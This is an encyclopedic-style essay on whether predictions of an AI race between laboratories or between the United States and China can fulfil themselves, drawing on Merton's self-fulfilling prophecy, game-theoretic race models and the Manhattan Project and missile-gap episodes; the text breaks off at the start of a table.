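# Self-fulfilling predictions of an AI race

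## What it means for a race prediction to fulfil itself

Since at least 2017, company leaders, investors, politicians and essayists have described the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as a race, either among companies or between the United States and China. Some say that rivals are already competing to build advanced AI first, and others say that they inevitably will. Both kinds of public claim are race predictions.

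A prediction of an AI race can help cause one if the competitors believe it, because their behaviour depends partly on what they expect of each other. A laboratory that would otherwise spend an extra year on safety testing may give up the year if it expects a rival to use the time to get ahead, and the rival may reason the same way. Verity Harding, a former head of policy at the AI company DeepMind, called the picture of an American-Chinese arms race "a self-fulfilling prophecy" in June 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes "self-fulfilling cycles" in which competitive rhetoric justifies the behaviour that makes everyone less secure.

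The charge that a prediction helped cause the race is hard to prove. People who predict the race can reply that they are describing what they see, and a race that was coming anyway would also make their prediction come true.

### Merton's bank

The term comes from the sociologist Robert K. Merton, whose paper *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) defined it as "a false definition of the situation" that evokes "a new behavior which makes the originally false conception come true". His example is an invented bank that is sound in 1932. One Wednesday an unusual number of depositors turn up, a rumour spreads that the bank cannot pay, and more people hurry to withdraw their savings. No bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once, so the bank fails and the rumour, false when it began, becomes true.

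Merton gave a brief example of a self-fulfilling prophecy that resembles an arms race. Two nations come to believe that war between them is "inevitable". Each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, the stockpiles grow, and the expectation of war helps to bring it about. Those who predicted the war then cite it as proof that they were right from the start, and Merton called the result a "reign of error". He pointed out that forecasts in astronomy do not have this effect, since predicting the return of Halley's comet does not alter its orbit.

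*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) describes the idea as a causal sequence in which X believes that Y is a certain way, X acts on that belief, and the act makes Y that way. The belief is self-fulfilling if Y would have turned out differently had X believed something else. This definition drops Merton's requirement that the belief be false at the outset, which is hard to apply when there is no fact yet for the belief to misstate. In Biggs's example, police attack an unruly crowd because they expect violence, and the attack leads to violence. There may be no answer to whether the crowd was violent beforehand, but it is at least sensible to ask whether it would have gone home had the police held back. Race predictions are often of this kind, since the rival may not have decided anything when somebody forecasts its decision.

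Biggs adds a second condition, that at least some of the people involved misunderstand the process, as the depositors do when they fail to see that their own withdrawals made the bank fail. British drivers keep left because other drivers do, but they know this, so Biggs does not count it as a self-fulfilling prophecy. This condition seems too strict for an AI race, because race talk can help cause a race even among people who understand its effect. An executive may know that such talk encourages racing and still join the race because everyone else has.

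### Accuracy, prophecy and advocacy

A race prediction fulfils itself when people believe it and act on it, causing a race that might not have happened otherwise. A prediction can also be accurate without fulfilling itself, when the race would have happened without the forecast. A self-defeating prediction, which Merton called a "suicidal prophecy" in a footnote, turns out wrong because people believe it and act to prevent what it foretells. For example, a warning about an AI race could frighten two governments into a treaty that prevents the race, and so do a great deal of good even though its prediction was wrong.

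Advocacy worded as prediction is a different category, because it is defined by what the speaker is trying to do, whether or not the forecast comes true. Biggs finds it in Marxism and in neoclassical economics, both of which mix claims about how the world is with claims about how it ought to be. He parodies the reasoning as "The revolution is inevitable, and so we should foment it!" and notes that the combination motivates people even though the logic is poor. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Donald Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which is an instruction phrased as a statement of fact. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essays are a much longer example, since they forecast a government-led AI project and also urged the United States to compete hard.

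An investor who stands to profit from an AI race can still predict one correctly, so an advocate's financial motive is only weak evidence that the prediction is wrong.

### What the competitors expect to win

Most race predictions concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Rendall and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires AI to do this work at least as well as the most competent people. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. Rendall and colleagues suggest it could perhaps be as far ahead of humans as humans are of fieldmice. Superintelligence might follow AGI quickly if AI systems take over the research that produces better AI.

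Coming second looks so dangerous because the winner might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes how people who believe in this possibility expect it to happen. They expect even a small lead to widen by itself once AI does AI research. The leader would then use its better systems to develop weapons and defences, until it could disarm everyone else with little loss to itself.

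Many experts do not expect the first country to build superintelligence to gain a decisive advantage. Amadori and colleagues describe one school that expects humans to lose control of superintelligence, whoever builds it, and another that expects AI to replace much human work without upending the military balance. Rendall and colleagues report the political scientist James Fearon's argument that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against a superintelligence. Other analysts think espionage would soon erase any lead. The winner's advantage is therefore also a prediction. A government that believes it can hardly accept second place, and has much more reason to hurry than one that doesn't.

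It also matters who is supposed to be racing. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) treats the corporate race and the military race between states separately. Companies compete for researchers, customers and capital, usually under governments that could impose the same rules on all of them. States have no such authority above them, which makes a race to the bottom harder to stop. A prediction can be right about one race and wrong about the other. Rendall and colleagues find it far from clear that the United States and China are racing to superintelligence, even if companies are.

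People mix up the two contests when they argue, sometimes to somebody's benefit. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, technology companies play up fears of foreign competition to keep domestic regulation light.

### Three channels

A race prediction can fulfil itself only through its effect on people, mainly by changing what rivals expect, where investors put their money, and what governments do.

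When a prediction fulfils itself through rivals' expectations, the process resembles what scholars of international relations call the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe and respond in kind. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) describes the standard mechanism, in which one state fields or demonstrates a new capability, its rivals feel pressure to match it, and each side's view of the other hardens. That cycle starts with an action, so a prediction can start it only if rivals react to words as they would to a new capability. This is more plausible for AI than it was for bombers because, as Rendall and colleagues observe, AI is hard to count and assessments of it are often wrong. A government that cannot count its rival's systems has to give more weight to what the rival's executives and officials say.

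Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that a country which races changes its opponent's perceived incentives and may cause the opponent to start racing too, "potentially making AGI Racing a self-fulfilling prophecy". Their argument is about racing itself, and it extends to talk about racing only if the opponent takes the talk as evidence that a race is coming and would otherwise have preferred to hold back.

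The second route is investment. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) describes how technology hype makes investors think an opportunity is about to close, so they invest early for fear of missing out. Companies use the money to hire researchers and buy chips, which may create a competitor that did not exist before. The paper is theoretical and draws on statements by industry figures. It explains why such hype is appealing but does not estimate how much would have been invested without it.

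Belief can move money quickly. Biggs recounts the original Ponzi scheme in Boston, whose first agent recruited seventeen investors in January 1920. In July the scheme drew about twenty thousand people, although the postal-coupon trade behind it was never feasible. Early investors received their promised returns from later investors' deposits and told their friends. AI companies, unlike Ponzi, have products, but the case suggests how a funding race could become real even if the prize that justified it never appeared.

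For government policy, the useful concept is securitisation, in which a speaker with some standing presents an issue as a threat to the survival of something precious. If the relevant audience agrees, exceptional measures that ordinary politics would have blocked become possible. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave the theory its best-known statement in 1998. The number of deaths an issue causes does not determine whether it is securitised. In most countries, road traffic kills far more people than terrorism but does not lead to emergency powers.

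The response to a warning about AI depends largely on what the speaker says is in danger. Speed is the obvious remedy if China threatens the nation, while joint restraint seems more fitting if AI threatens humanity. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes large technology companies promoting the warning about China in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. Rivals can see what the government then does, whether it pays for chips or limits what a rival may buy, so a prediction that changes policy also affects what rivals expect.

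### The four-step test

A race prediction has fulfilled itself only if four things are true. Each needs its own evidence.

1. The outcome was open when the prediction appeared. The evidence lies in the rivals' plans and budgets at the time, and in signs that people with the power to decide were still weighing restraint. If a rival had already committed itself, the prediction was accurate and no more.
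2. Rivals or funders believed the prediction. Private letters, minutes and testimony count for more here than speeches, since a minister or chief executive may repeat a race story that suits them without holding it.
3. They acted because of it. This takes a change of course that comes after the belief, and reasons recorded near the moment of decision. Profit or prestige should not be enough to explain the act alone.
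4. Their acts produced the predicted competition. Rivals must have responded to those acts, and the competition that resulted must be one that would not otherwise have come, or not in that form.

The belief people give as their reason for acting is not always their motive. Merton applied his idea mainly to racial discrimination. He argued that white Americans underfunded black schools because they believed black pupils were inferior, and that the bad schooling then produced results that seemed to confirm the belief. Biggs suspects that the belief was largely a rationalisation for hatred and fear, so correcting it would have changed little. A company that wants to build AGI for money or glory may likewise cite a foreign rival as a convenient reason.

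People can act sincerely on very thin evidence when one possible mistake is much worse than the other. Biggs notes that a depositor who withdraws from a sound bank loses almost nothing, while one who stays with a failing bank loses everything, and waiting for better information only adds to the danger. Anyone who believes that the winner of an AI race would gain a decisive strategic advantage is in roughly the same position. The analogy makes racing look a little safer than it is, since Rendall and colleagues expect a race to take time and resources away from safety research.

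The fourth step is the hardest to establish because it depends on what would have happened without the prediction. Observing a race is not enough to tell whether forecasters foresaw it or helped to cause it. Psychologists can get round this problem with experiments. They tell teachers that certain pupils, in fact chosen at random, have unusual potential, and compare test results at the end of the year. In a pooled analysis that Biggs cites, the effect under favourable conditions was about a third of a standard deviation on IQ tests, enough to put 63% of the favoured pupils above the median of the others. Researchers cannot randomly assign race predictions, so they have to rely on archives, timing and comparisons between historical cases, which provide weaker evidence.

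Merton's own example of a self-fulfilling prophecy, a run that ruins a sound bank, is plausible but misleading. Biggs reviewed the statistical studies of American bank runs and found that runs did force some sound banks to suspend withdrawals for a time, but there is little evidence that they often destroyed solvent ones. The banks that failed in the 1930s, including those in the Chicago panic of 1932, already differed in their finances from the banks that survived. Sound banks could last because large depositors, who knew more, kept their confidence. The runs on record therefore seem to have been mostly a response to banks' existing weakness. People who think the AI race was coming anyway can cite this as a strong precedent.

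A prediction may also fulfil itself only in part. In another experiment Biggs describes, researchers secretly reversed a music website's popularity ranking. Listeners followed the false ranking and the worst songs did well, but over time the very best ones climbed back. A race prediction might similarly bring forward or enlarge a competition that the commercial value of AI would have produced in some form. The evidence then has to show how much earlier the race came, how much larger it grew and which competitors would otherwise have stayed out.

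Academics were concerned about the race narrative before the current AI boom. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) considered the risks of the narrative as well as those of an actual race, among them corner-cutting on safety and governance and a greater chance of conflict. They accepted that the narrative had some basis, since research groups were competing for a small pool of talented people and China had announced that it wanted global leadership. They also looked for other ways to describe the rush to build powerful AI that might encourage collaboration.

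Their separation of the talk from the race is useful because talk can do harm even where the fourth step fails. A government that believes it is in a race may drop safety rules to win, even if its rival never races. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, but might feel compelled to if the American narrative took hold. If they are right, talk of a race could already be harming the United States, even though the prediction has not come true.

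## When a prediction can change what rivals do

The first step of the four-step test is to ask whether the outcome was open when somebody predicted a race, which depends on what the rivals want. If each side would hold back as long as the other did, a prediction can lead both to race. If each side would race whatever the other did, the prediction can be right without affecting what they do. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, gives a way to tell these cases apart.

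### A game with two stable outcomes

In this example, two laboratories must each choose whether to hold back or race. The numbers below are invented and represent how much a laboratory values each outcome.

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Both laboratories prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome. Racing alone is slightly worse, because it brings a lead but also a greater chance of an accident. Holding back while the rival races is the worst outcome. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or stag hunt, in which each side does best by doing what it expects the other to do. The game is stable when both sides hold back or both race, because neither could then do better by changing course alone.

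A laboratory that cannot see its rival's plans has to estimate the probability, p, that the rival will race. Holding back then yields 4(1 − p) on average, and racing yields 3(1 − p) + 2p = 3 − p. Holding back is better only when p is below 1/3.

Suppose p starts at 0.2. The expected payoff is 3.2 from holding back and 2.8 from racing, so the laboratory holds back, as does a rival that reasons the same way. Then a well-known executive announces that the race is on, and the laboratory's p rises to 0.5. The expected payoff is now 2 from holding back and 2.5 from racing, so the laboratory races. Even if the rival ignored the announcement, it notices the laboratory's hiring and chip orders and concludes that the laboratory is racing. The rival's payoff is then 2 from racing and 0 from holding back, so it races too. The executive's claim has come true, and each laboratory gets 2 instead of the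 4 it would have got if both had held back.

Neither the technology nor either laboratory's preferences changed. The prediction had to raise p past the threshold to have an effect. Raising p from 0.05 to 0.3 would have left it below the threshold, and raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 would have changed nothing because the laboratory would already have been racing. A prediction of restraint can also fulfil itself if it lowers p from 0.5 to 0.2 for both laboratories before either has acted.

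Talk can also start a race without changing p. Predictions of a race usually come with a warning about how terrible second place would be. If that warning leads a laboratory to value holding back alone at −4 instead of 0, the threshold for racing falls from 1/3 to 1/7. The laboratory will then race even at its original suspicion of 0.2.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people follow a rival into taking risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), paired participants chose repeatedly between Safe and Unsafe development. Unsafe choices paid more immediately and moved a player 1.5 steps instead of 1, but added to that player's own risk of a setback. The results did not support the preregistered hypotheses, which concerned the size of the risk and people's appetite for it. In a further analysis of 338 participants,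 players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had, and falling behind also encouraged it. This finding needs to be replicated because it emerged after the planned hypotheses failed. The players were also reacting to moves they had seen, so the experiment is much more relevant to how a race spreads than to whether a forecast can start one.

### When the rival would race anyway

If the payoff for racing alone is 5 instead of 3, the expected payoff is 5 − 3p for racing and still 4 − 4p for holding back. Racing is then better by 1 + p, whatever the value of p. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by competing, whatever the other does. A prediction of a race would be correct, but the race would happen without it. Both laboratories would still prefer mutual restraint, but reassurance cannot bring it about. They need something that changes the payoffs, such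 as a treaty with penalties.

Which game the rivals are in therefore depends on whether winning alone is worth more than mutual restraint. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, analyzes a race to superintelligence in which the winner either controls its system and takes the prize or loses control and ruins everyone. The race is a prisoner's dilemma when the chance of ruin is low and becomes an assurance game when that chance passes a threshold. If ruin is as bad as victory is good, the threshold is 50%. If ruin is nine times as bad, it is 10%, and if ruin is 99 times as bad, it is 1%.

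This calculation does not depend on how bad it would be to lose to the rival. Fear of losing therefore cannot turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, although it does mean that less suspicion is needed to start a race. Katzke and Futerman (2024) reach a similar view of the game in *The Manhattan Trap*. They start from the racers' own premise that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and argue that this would make a race so dangerous that states face a problem of trust and would do better to cooperate.

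Advocates of racing often seem to be describing an assurance game without realizing it. *Against racing to AGI* lists four assumptions that usually support their case, and the last is that some other actor is racing or probably will. Advocates wouldn't need that assumption in a prisoner's dilemma, because racing would be the better choice whatever the other actor did.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a single model that contains both kinds of game, along with a third. Two firms choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at a fixed speed, and the risk of disaster grows as the leading firm gets further ahead of safety. When the risk is low, perpetual racing is stable and perpetual restraint is not. When it is high, the reverse holds. In between, both are stable, and a firm's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. In one example,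 a leader who slows down against a rival that never will earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, about 1.5% less than the 0.3448 it would earn by racing at once, so it races. If the rival were also prepared to slow down, the leader would earn more by slowing down than by racing.

### Speed, safety and what teams know about each other

In the simple games a laboratory either races or doesn't, but a real laboratory can go slightly faster by being slightly less careful. The best-known model of that choice is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, µ, and picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's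 AI works safely with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster, so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one.

Success is worth 1 to the winner and a disaster is worth 0. A team that loses to a safe rival gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and at e = 0 teams don't care who wins. When µ is large, skill mostly decides the contest, so teams gain little by taking fewer safety precautions.

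Each team weighs the better chance of winning that comes with lower safety against the greater chance that its victory ends in disaster. What it decides depends on what it knows:

- If no team knows any capability, even its own, all choose the same safety level. It is µ divided by e times the number of teams, up to a maximum of 1.
- If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams gamble and strong ones are more careful.
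- If every team knows every capability, the most capable one wins. Its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, again up to 1.

With two teams, full enmity and µ = 2, these rules give a probability of disaster of zero when teams know nothing, 33% when they know only their own capability and about 42% when they know everything. Teams that know nothing are careful because they cannot tell whether a small cut in safety would help them win. A leader who sees a rival just behind has reason to cut safety, because otherwise the rival could profitably cut its own precautions and overtake. With low enmity and low µ, knowing everything can be safer than knowing only one's own capability, but knowing nothing is safest throughout. Extra competitors usually raise the risk. With five ignorant teams instead of two, the probability of disaster in this example rises from zero to 60%.

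Armstrong and colleagues assume that the teams' information is accurate, but their rule for the leader also shows what a false prediction of a race could do. Suppose that e = 1 and the leader is 0.8 ahead. If the leader knows this, it chooses a safety level of 0.8 and runs a 20% risk of disaster. If somebody persuades it that the rival is only 0.2 behind, it chooses a safety level of 0.2 and the risk rises to 80%. The risk rises even though the rival, knowing it is too far behind to win even without precautions, does nothing.

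A leader can also make the opposite mistake and overestimate its lead. If it is 0.2 ahead but thinks its lead is 0.8, it will choose a safety level of 0.8. A rival who knows the truth can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just under 0.6, which makes the risk of disaster about 40%. Had both teams known the truth, the leader would have won with a risk of 80%. Overestimating its lead therefore loses the leader the race but makes everyone safer. A false alarm endangers everyone, but the leader can't see in advance that it will lose anything, so leaders will probably try harder to avoid overestimating their lead.

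*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that an AGI project guard against false alarms by spending heavily on intelligence about Chinese progress, which Western observers have tended to overestimate.

Better information may not calm everyone down. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) contains conflicting views on this. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period of uncertainty in which states misjudge each other, and that a faster, more transparent race could be steadier. Miles Brundage thinks speed is itself the danger, because it makes companies and countries cut corners. Karl Mueller points out that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, even if they are wrong. Kreps's view and Armstrong and colleagues' model could both be right, because she is concerned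 about states that might attack through misunderstanding, while the teams in the model cut corners because they understand each other perfectly.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, find that openness can make firms more or less likely to stop, even within one model. Each of two firms suspects the other of being a "crazy type" that never stops. Quick news of a rival's decision makes it safer to stop first, since a reasonable rival will soon follow. It also reduces what a firm loses by carrying on until its rival has stopped. At middling levels of trust, speeding up the news can destroy an agreement to stop together, but speeding it up further can make it worthwhile for one firm to stop first.

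The amount of distrust needed to start a race also varies greatly. In one example, where continuing is extremely dangerous, the two firms can still stop together when each thinks there is only about an 8% chance that the other is reasonable. A prediction that the rival will never stop could start a race there only if it convinced the firms almost completely.

### Are the United States and China in a prisoner's dilemma?

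Two recent papers apply this kind of reasoning to states and appear to disagree. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) warn in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for the research organisation RAND, that two countries can get stuck racing even though both would be better off slowing down. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that self-interest could lead both countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

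In the RAND model, each country develops AGI at a baseline pace or accelerates by taking less care over risk. The first to succeed receives A and the second receives B. If only one accelerates, the other still has a chance, x, of succeeding first, where x is less than one half. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared harm, c, from misuse, loss of control or war. Accelerating when the rival doesn't therefore raises a country's expected payoff by (0.5 − x)(A − B), before subtracting c. If that gain exceeds c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, they are in a coordination game with the same two stable outcomes as the assurance game.

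Let A be 10, B be 2 and x be 0.25, so that the gain from accelerating alone is 2. If c is 1, both countries accelerate whatever they expect. If c is 3, a country holds back as long as it gives its rival less than a 1/3 chance of accelerating, the same threshold as in the invented game. If c is 20, the threshold is 90%. It never reaches 100%, however large c becomes, because a country that is certain its rival will accelerate bears the shared cost either way, and so accelerates too.

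That result comes from assuming that the whole danger arrives as soon as one side speeds up, so the other side's restraint saves nobody. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a similar assumption and reaches an even bleaker conclusion. If waiting has no effect on the chance of catastrophe, the severity of the catastrophe has no effect on the decision to deploy. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, calls this situation the "suicide region". Both governments know the technology is unsafe, but each is more afraid of the other getting it first. The article describes defeat as guaranteed for whoever holds back, but that is true only if the rival is certain to race, so the prediction of a race is already one of the article's premises.

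In Roussel and colleagues' model, each state either pauses, with maximum safety, or races, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins. The risk depends only on the winner's safety level, and a pausing state can still win, so pausing against a racing rival preserves some chance of a safe outcome. If losing control is bad enough, a state will pause even when it is sure that its rival is racing.

The paper measures how bad losing control would be against the value of winning safely. Its formulas can be applied to two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. Both states race if losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good, and both pause if it is more than about 8.9 times as bad. Their expectations of each other decide the outcome only between those figures, so a prediction of a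 race can fulfil itself only in that range. If losing control is twice as bad as a safe victory is good, a state races once it thinks the chance of its rival racing is above roughly 21%. If it is three times as bad, the threshold is about 52%, so the same speech could lead one government to race but not another that fears losing control more.

When one state is well ahead, it may pause because it is likely to win anyway and fears catastrophe, while the other state races in the hope of catching up. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome Subversion. A prediction that the second state will race is then correct, but it does not make the leader race too.

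The moratorium argument is weakest in how it defines a pause. In the evenly matched case, a state that pauses while its rival races still has an 18% chance of building superintelligence first, which implies that its programme has not fully stopped. If a moratorium means stopping completely, one country's restraint cannot put the careful side ahead, and a country sure that its rival will race has no reason to stop alone. The RAND assumption then looks closer to the truth. Roussel and colleagues' model better fits a state that continues slowly and carefully.

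Their claim that governments are becoming more afraid of losing control relies on open letters, polls, summits and new safety institutes, which show concern but are weak evidence that a government would give up a lead. Still, the two papers are more alike than their titles. In both, racing is inevitable when the danger looks small compared with the prize, and beliefs about the rival matter over a wide range of greater perceived danger. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also starts with a prisoner's dilemma and finds that cooperation becomes possible once he adds the cumulative risks of AGI.

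Forecasts about the technology can also encourage racing, even if they don't mention rivals. In a second version of the RAND model, the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives. Restraint can then survive even if a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma, because a country that accelerates loses all future cooperation. This works only if unhurried development brings better returns in the meantime than mutual acceleration, and AGI is unlikely in any given round. A forecast that AGI is near weakens the case for restraint, because countries then expect to have less future cooperation to lose. Roussel and colleagues find that certainty about the technology also encourages racing. If the uncertainty in the evenly matched example doubles, the two boundaries fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2, so pausing becomes rational at much lower levels of fear.

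Predictions of a race can change what rivals do by changing what they believe, but neither paper models differences in belief. Abraham and colleagues assume that the two countries have the same information and the same view of the risks. Roussel and colleagues treat the harm from losing control as an objective fact in their model and leave differing beliefs about it to future work.

### Speakers who gain from being believed

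A sensible listener considers how often the speaker would predict a race even if none were coming. To raise the listener's p from 0.2 to 0.5, the speaker must be four times as likely to predict a race when the rival is racing as when it is not. If the speaker is only twice as likely, p rises to 1/3, the point at which the laboratory in the first example is indifferent. If the speaker would predict a race either way, p stays at 0.2.

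Companies that want lighter regulation have an obvious motive to predict a race. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites OpenAI's warnings about "burdensome compliance requirements" and Google's wish for federal law to override state laws. Listeners should discount such self-interested statements, but that doesn't fully protect them. A government that dismisses a company's claims may still worry that its rival believes them and will act on them, and in an assurance game that worry is enough to start a race.

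Game theorists call a statement cheap talk if it has no direct effect on anyone's payoffs and nobody can check it. In the first game, a laboratory does better when its rival holds back, whether the laboratory itself races (3 instead of 2) or holds back (4 instead of 0). Even a laboratory that intends to race would therefore like to promise restraint, so its rival has little reason to believe such a promise when it is cheap talk. An announcement that the laboratory is racing should be more believable, since it encourages the rival to race too. But a chief executive's speech also reaches investors and officials, who may reward the laboratory for saying it is racing.

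Rivals can learn more from a large chip order than from a speech, because a laboratory that meant to hold back would lose a great deal of money by ordering chips it had no use for. A race prediction can therefore affect even rivals who doubt it. If it persuades investors, the laboratory can buy the chips, and rivals who ignored the talk may respond to the purchase. They can still misread it, because the same data centre can serve ordinary customers or train a more powerful model.

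Without some form of inspection, restraint is much harder to demonstrate than racing. Rivals can watch a data centre go up, but they cannot easily tell that a country has held back from a training run. Abraham and colleagues conclude that countries need ways to verify each other's commitments, since in all their games a country wants to accelerate if it believes its rival will. Fudenberg and Koh reach a similar conclusion about firms that keep new models secret until release. At intermediate levels of risk, these firms can sustain mutual slowing only if the delay before release is short, because a longer delay lets a cheat build a bigger lead before anyone can respond.

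## The German bomb and the missile gap

Rendall and colleagues report that in 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essays of that year drew on the same precedent. Critics cite the Manhattan Project as a warning. Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022), call it a mistaken sprint, because the United States was hurrying to beat Germany to a bomb that Germany was not building. They think the United States made a similar mistake over Soviet missiles in the late 1950s. Governments have since opened many files on both episodes, so historians can compare what officials believed with what was true.

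### The German bomb

Allied scientists had good reason to think Germany might be ahead. Experiments by Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Germany had led to the discovery of nuclear fission in December 1938, according to an article in the New York Review of Books. According to HistoryNet, the Germans began uranium research two years before the Americans. When the Allies attacked a Norwegian plant that made heavy water, an ingredient for a reactor, the Germans quickly repaired it. Albert Einstein, Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi supported an American bomb mainly because they feared a German one.

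In *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026) put the German project's wartime budget at about 10 million marks, against 2 billion dollars for the Manhattan Project. They estimate that 2 billion marks would have burdened the German economy about as much as 2 billion dollars did the American one, so Germany's effort was roughly 1/200 as large. The German army withdrew from the project in early 1942 because it needed weapons that would be ready sooner. In June the armaments minister, Albert Speer, decided that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and backed the V-2 rocket instead. The United States formally set up the Manhattan Project two months later.

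Historians still disagree about how hard the German physicists tried. Mark Walker, the leading historian of the subject, thinks they did as much as they could with the materials they had. Popp and colleagues think the physicists never understood how a bomb would work, and that a German bomb programme "was never started". Neither side believes that the German state attempted the industrial effort a bomb required. But Popp and colleagues estimate that an all-out project begun by about mid-1940 could have produced a few plutonium bombs in 1944. Fear of a German bomb was reasonable in 1939, but it was out of date by the time the Americans acted on it at full scale.

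It is unclear when the Allies could have known this. Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018) argues that by summer 1942 Britain could tell the work was still experimental from where Germany was sending its heavy water, but failed to tell Washington. The Federation of American Scientists (1994) dates the British discovery to summer 1943 and adds that the Americans did not accept the little they heard.

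In 1944 the Americans found out for themselves that Germany had no bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, took control of atomic intelligence in summer 1943 and had strong evidence a little over a year later (Houghton, 2013, *The Principal Uncertainty*). The Alsos mission followed the Allied armies looking for German nuclear work. In November 1944 its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded that Germany had no bomb. *The Race for the Bomb*, from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, reports that he thought Germany unlikely to get one "in a reasonable time".

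Earlier reassurance might not have helped. Wellerstein (2016), in *Historical thoughts on Michael Frayn's Copenhagen*, considers what would have happened if Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading nuclear physicist, had told the Danish physicist Niels Bohr in 1941 that Germany was not building a bomb. He thinks few people would have believed it without proof, and that the Allied project had too much momentum by the time Bohr joined it.

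### Why the work went on

The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project to deter Hitler from using a bomb. In *Rotblat Account*, written forty years later, he recalls hearing the project's director, Leslie Groves, say over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. By the end of that year it was clear that Germany had given up its own bomb project, and Rotblat sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

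Most of Rotblat's colleagues stayed. The reason they gave him most often was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. Rotblat considered the scientists who gave these reasons to be the minority with a social conscience, and thought the majority were content to let other people decide what to do with their work.

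The timing also made the project hard to stop. The workforce had peaked at about 125,000 in mid-1944, and the first of the large reactors that made plutonium had started up that September, so Goudsmit's news came just as the most expensive part of the project was beginning to produce results. The project's aim had also been changing. Byers writes in *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* (2002) that fear of a German bomb was already fading in 1943. Wellerstein describes a gradual shift from building a deterrent against Germany to building a weapon for first use against Japan.

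Fear of a German bomb meets most of the four-step test. The outcome was open in 1939, the scientists sincerely believed that Germany might get there first, and their belief helped start an enormous project. But the project did not cause Germany to race. The Americans worked in secret, and *Bomb Apologetics* (Bernstein and Cassidy, 1995) recounts that the German physicists thought they were far ahead until they heard about Hiroshima. Wellerstein includes this lack of fear among the reasons Germany never got a bomb. Unlike the second laboratory in the invented game, Germany noticed nothing to respond to. An AGI project could hardly count on going unnoticed by its rivals.

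The American bomb did help the Soviet Union, which Belfield and Ruhl argue could not have built its own so quickly without American secrets to steal. This was a serious drawback of rushing to build the bomb, but it doesn't make the original prediction self-fulfilling, because the scientists had predicted a race with Germany. A nuclear race with the Soviet Union might also have come anyway, some years later. Belfield and Ruhl still think the scientists were right to push for a bomb in 1942, given how little they knew.

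### The missile gap

The missile gap was a supposed Soviet lead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could hit the United States from Soviet territory. The Soviet Union announced a successful ICBM test in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October. That December, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 operational ICBMs sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961. The figure comes from a 1968 review by Howard Stoertz of the CIA, included in the agency's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970). By February 1960, the forecast for mid-1961 had fallen to between 140 and 200.

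*Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) records that the agencies disagreed. The table compares their 1960 forecasts with the joint estimate of September 1961, which the State Department's Office of the Historian has published as *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

| Source of the figures | Soviet ICBMs in 1961 | Soviet ICBMs in mid-1963 |
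|---|---|---|
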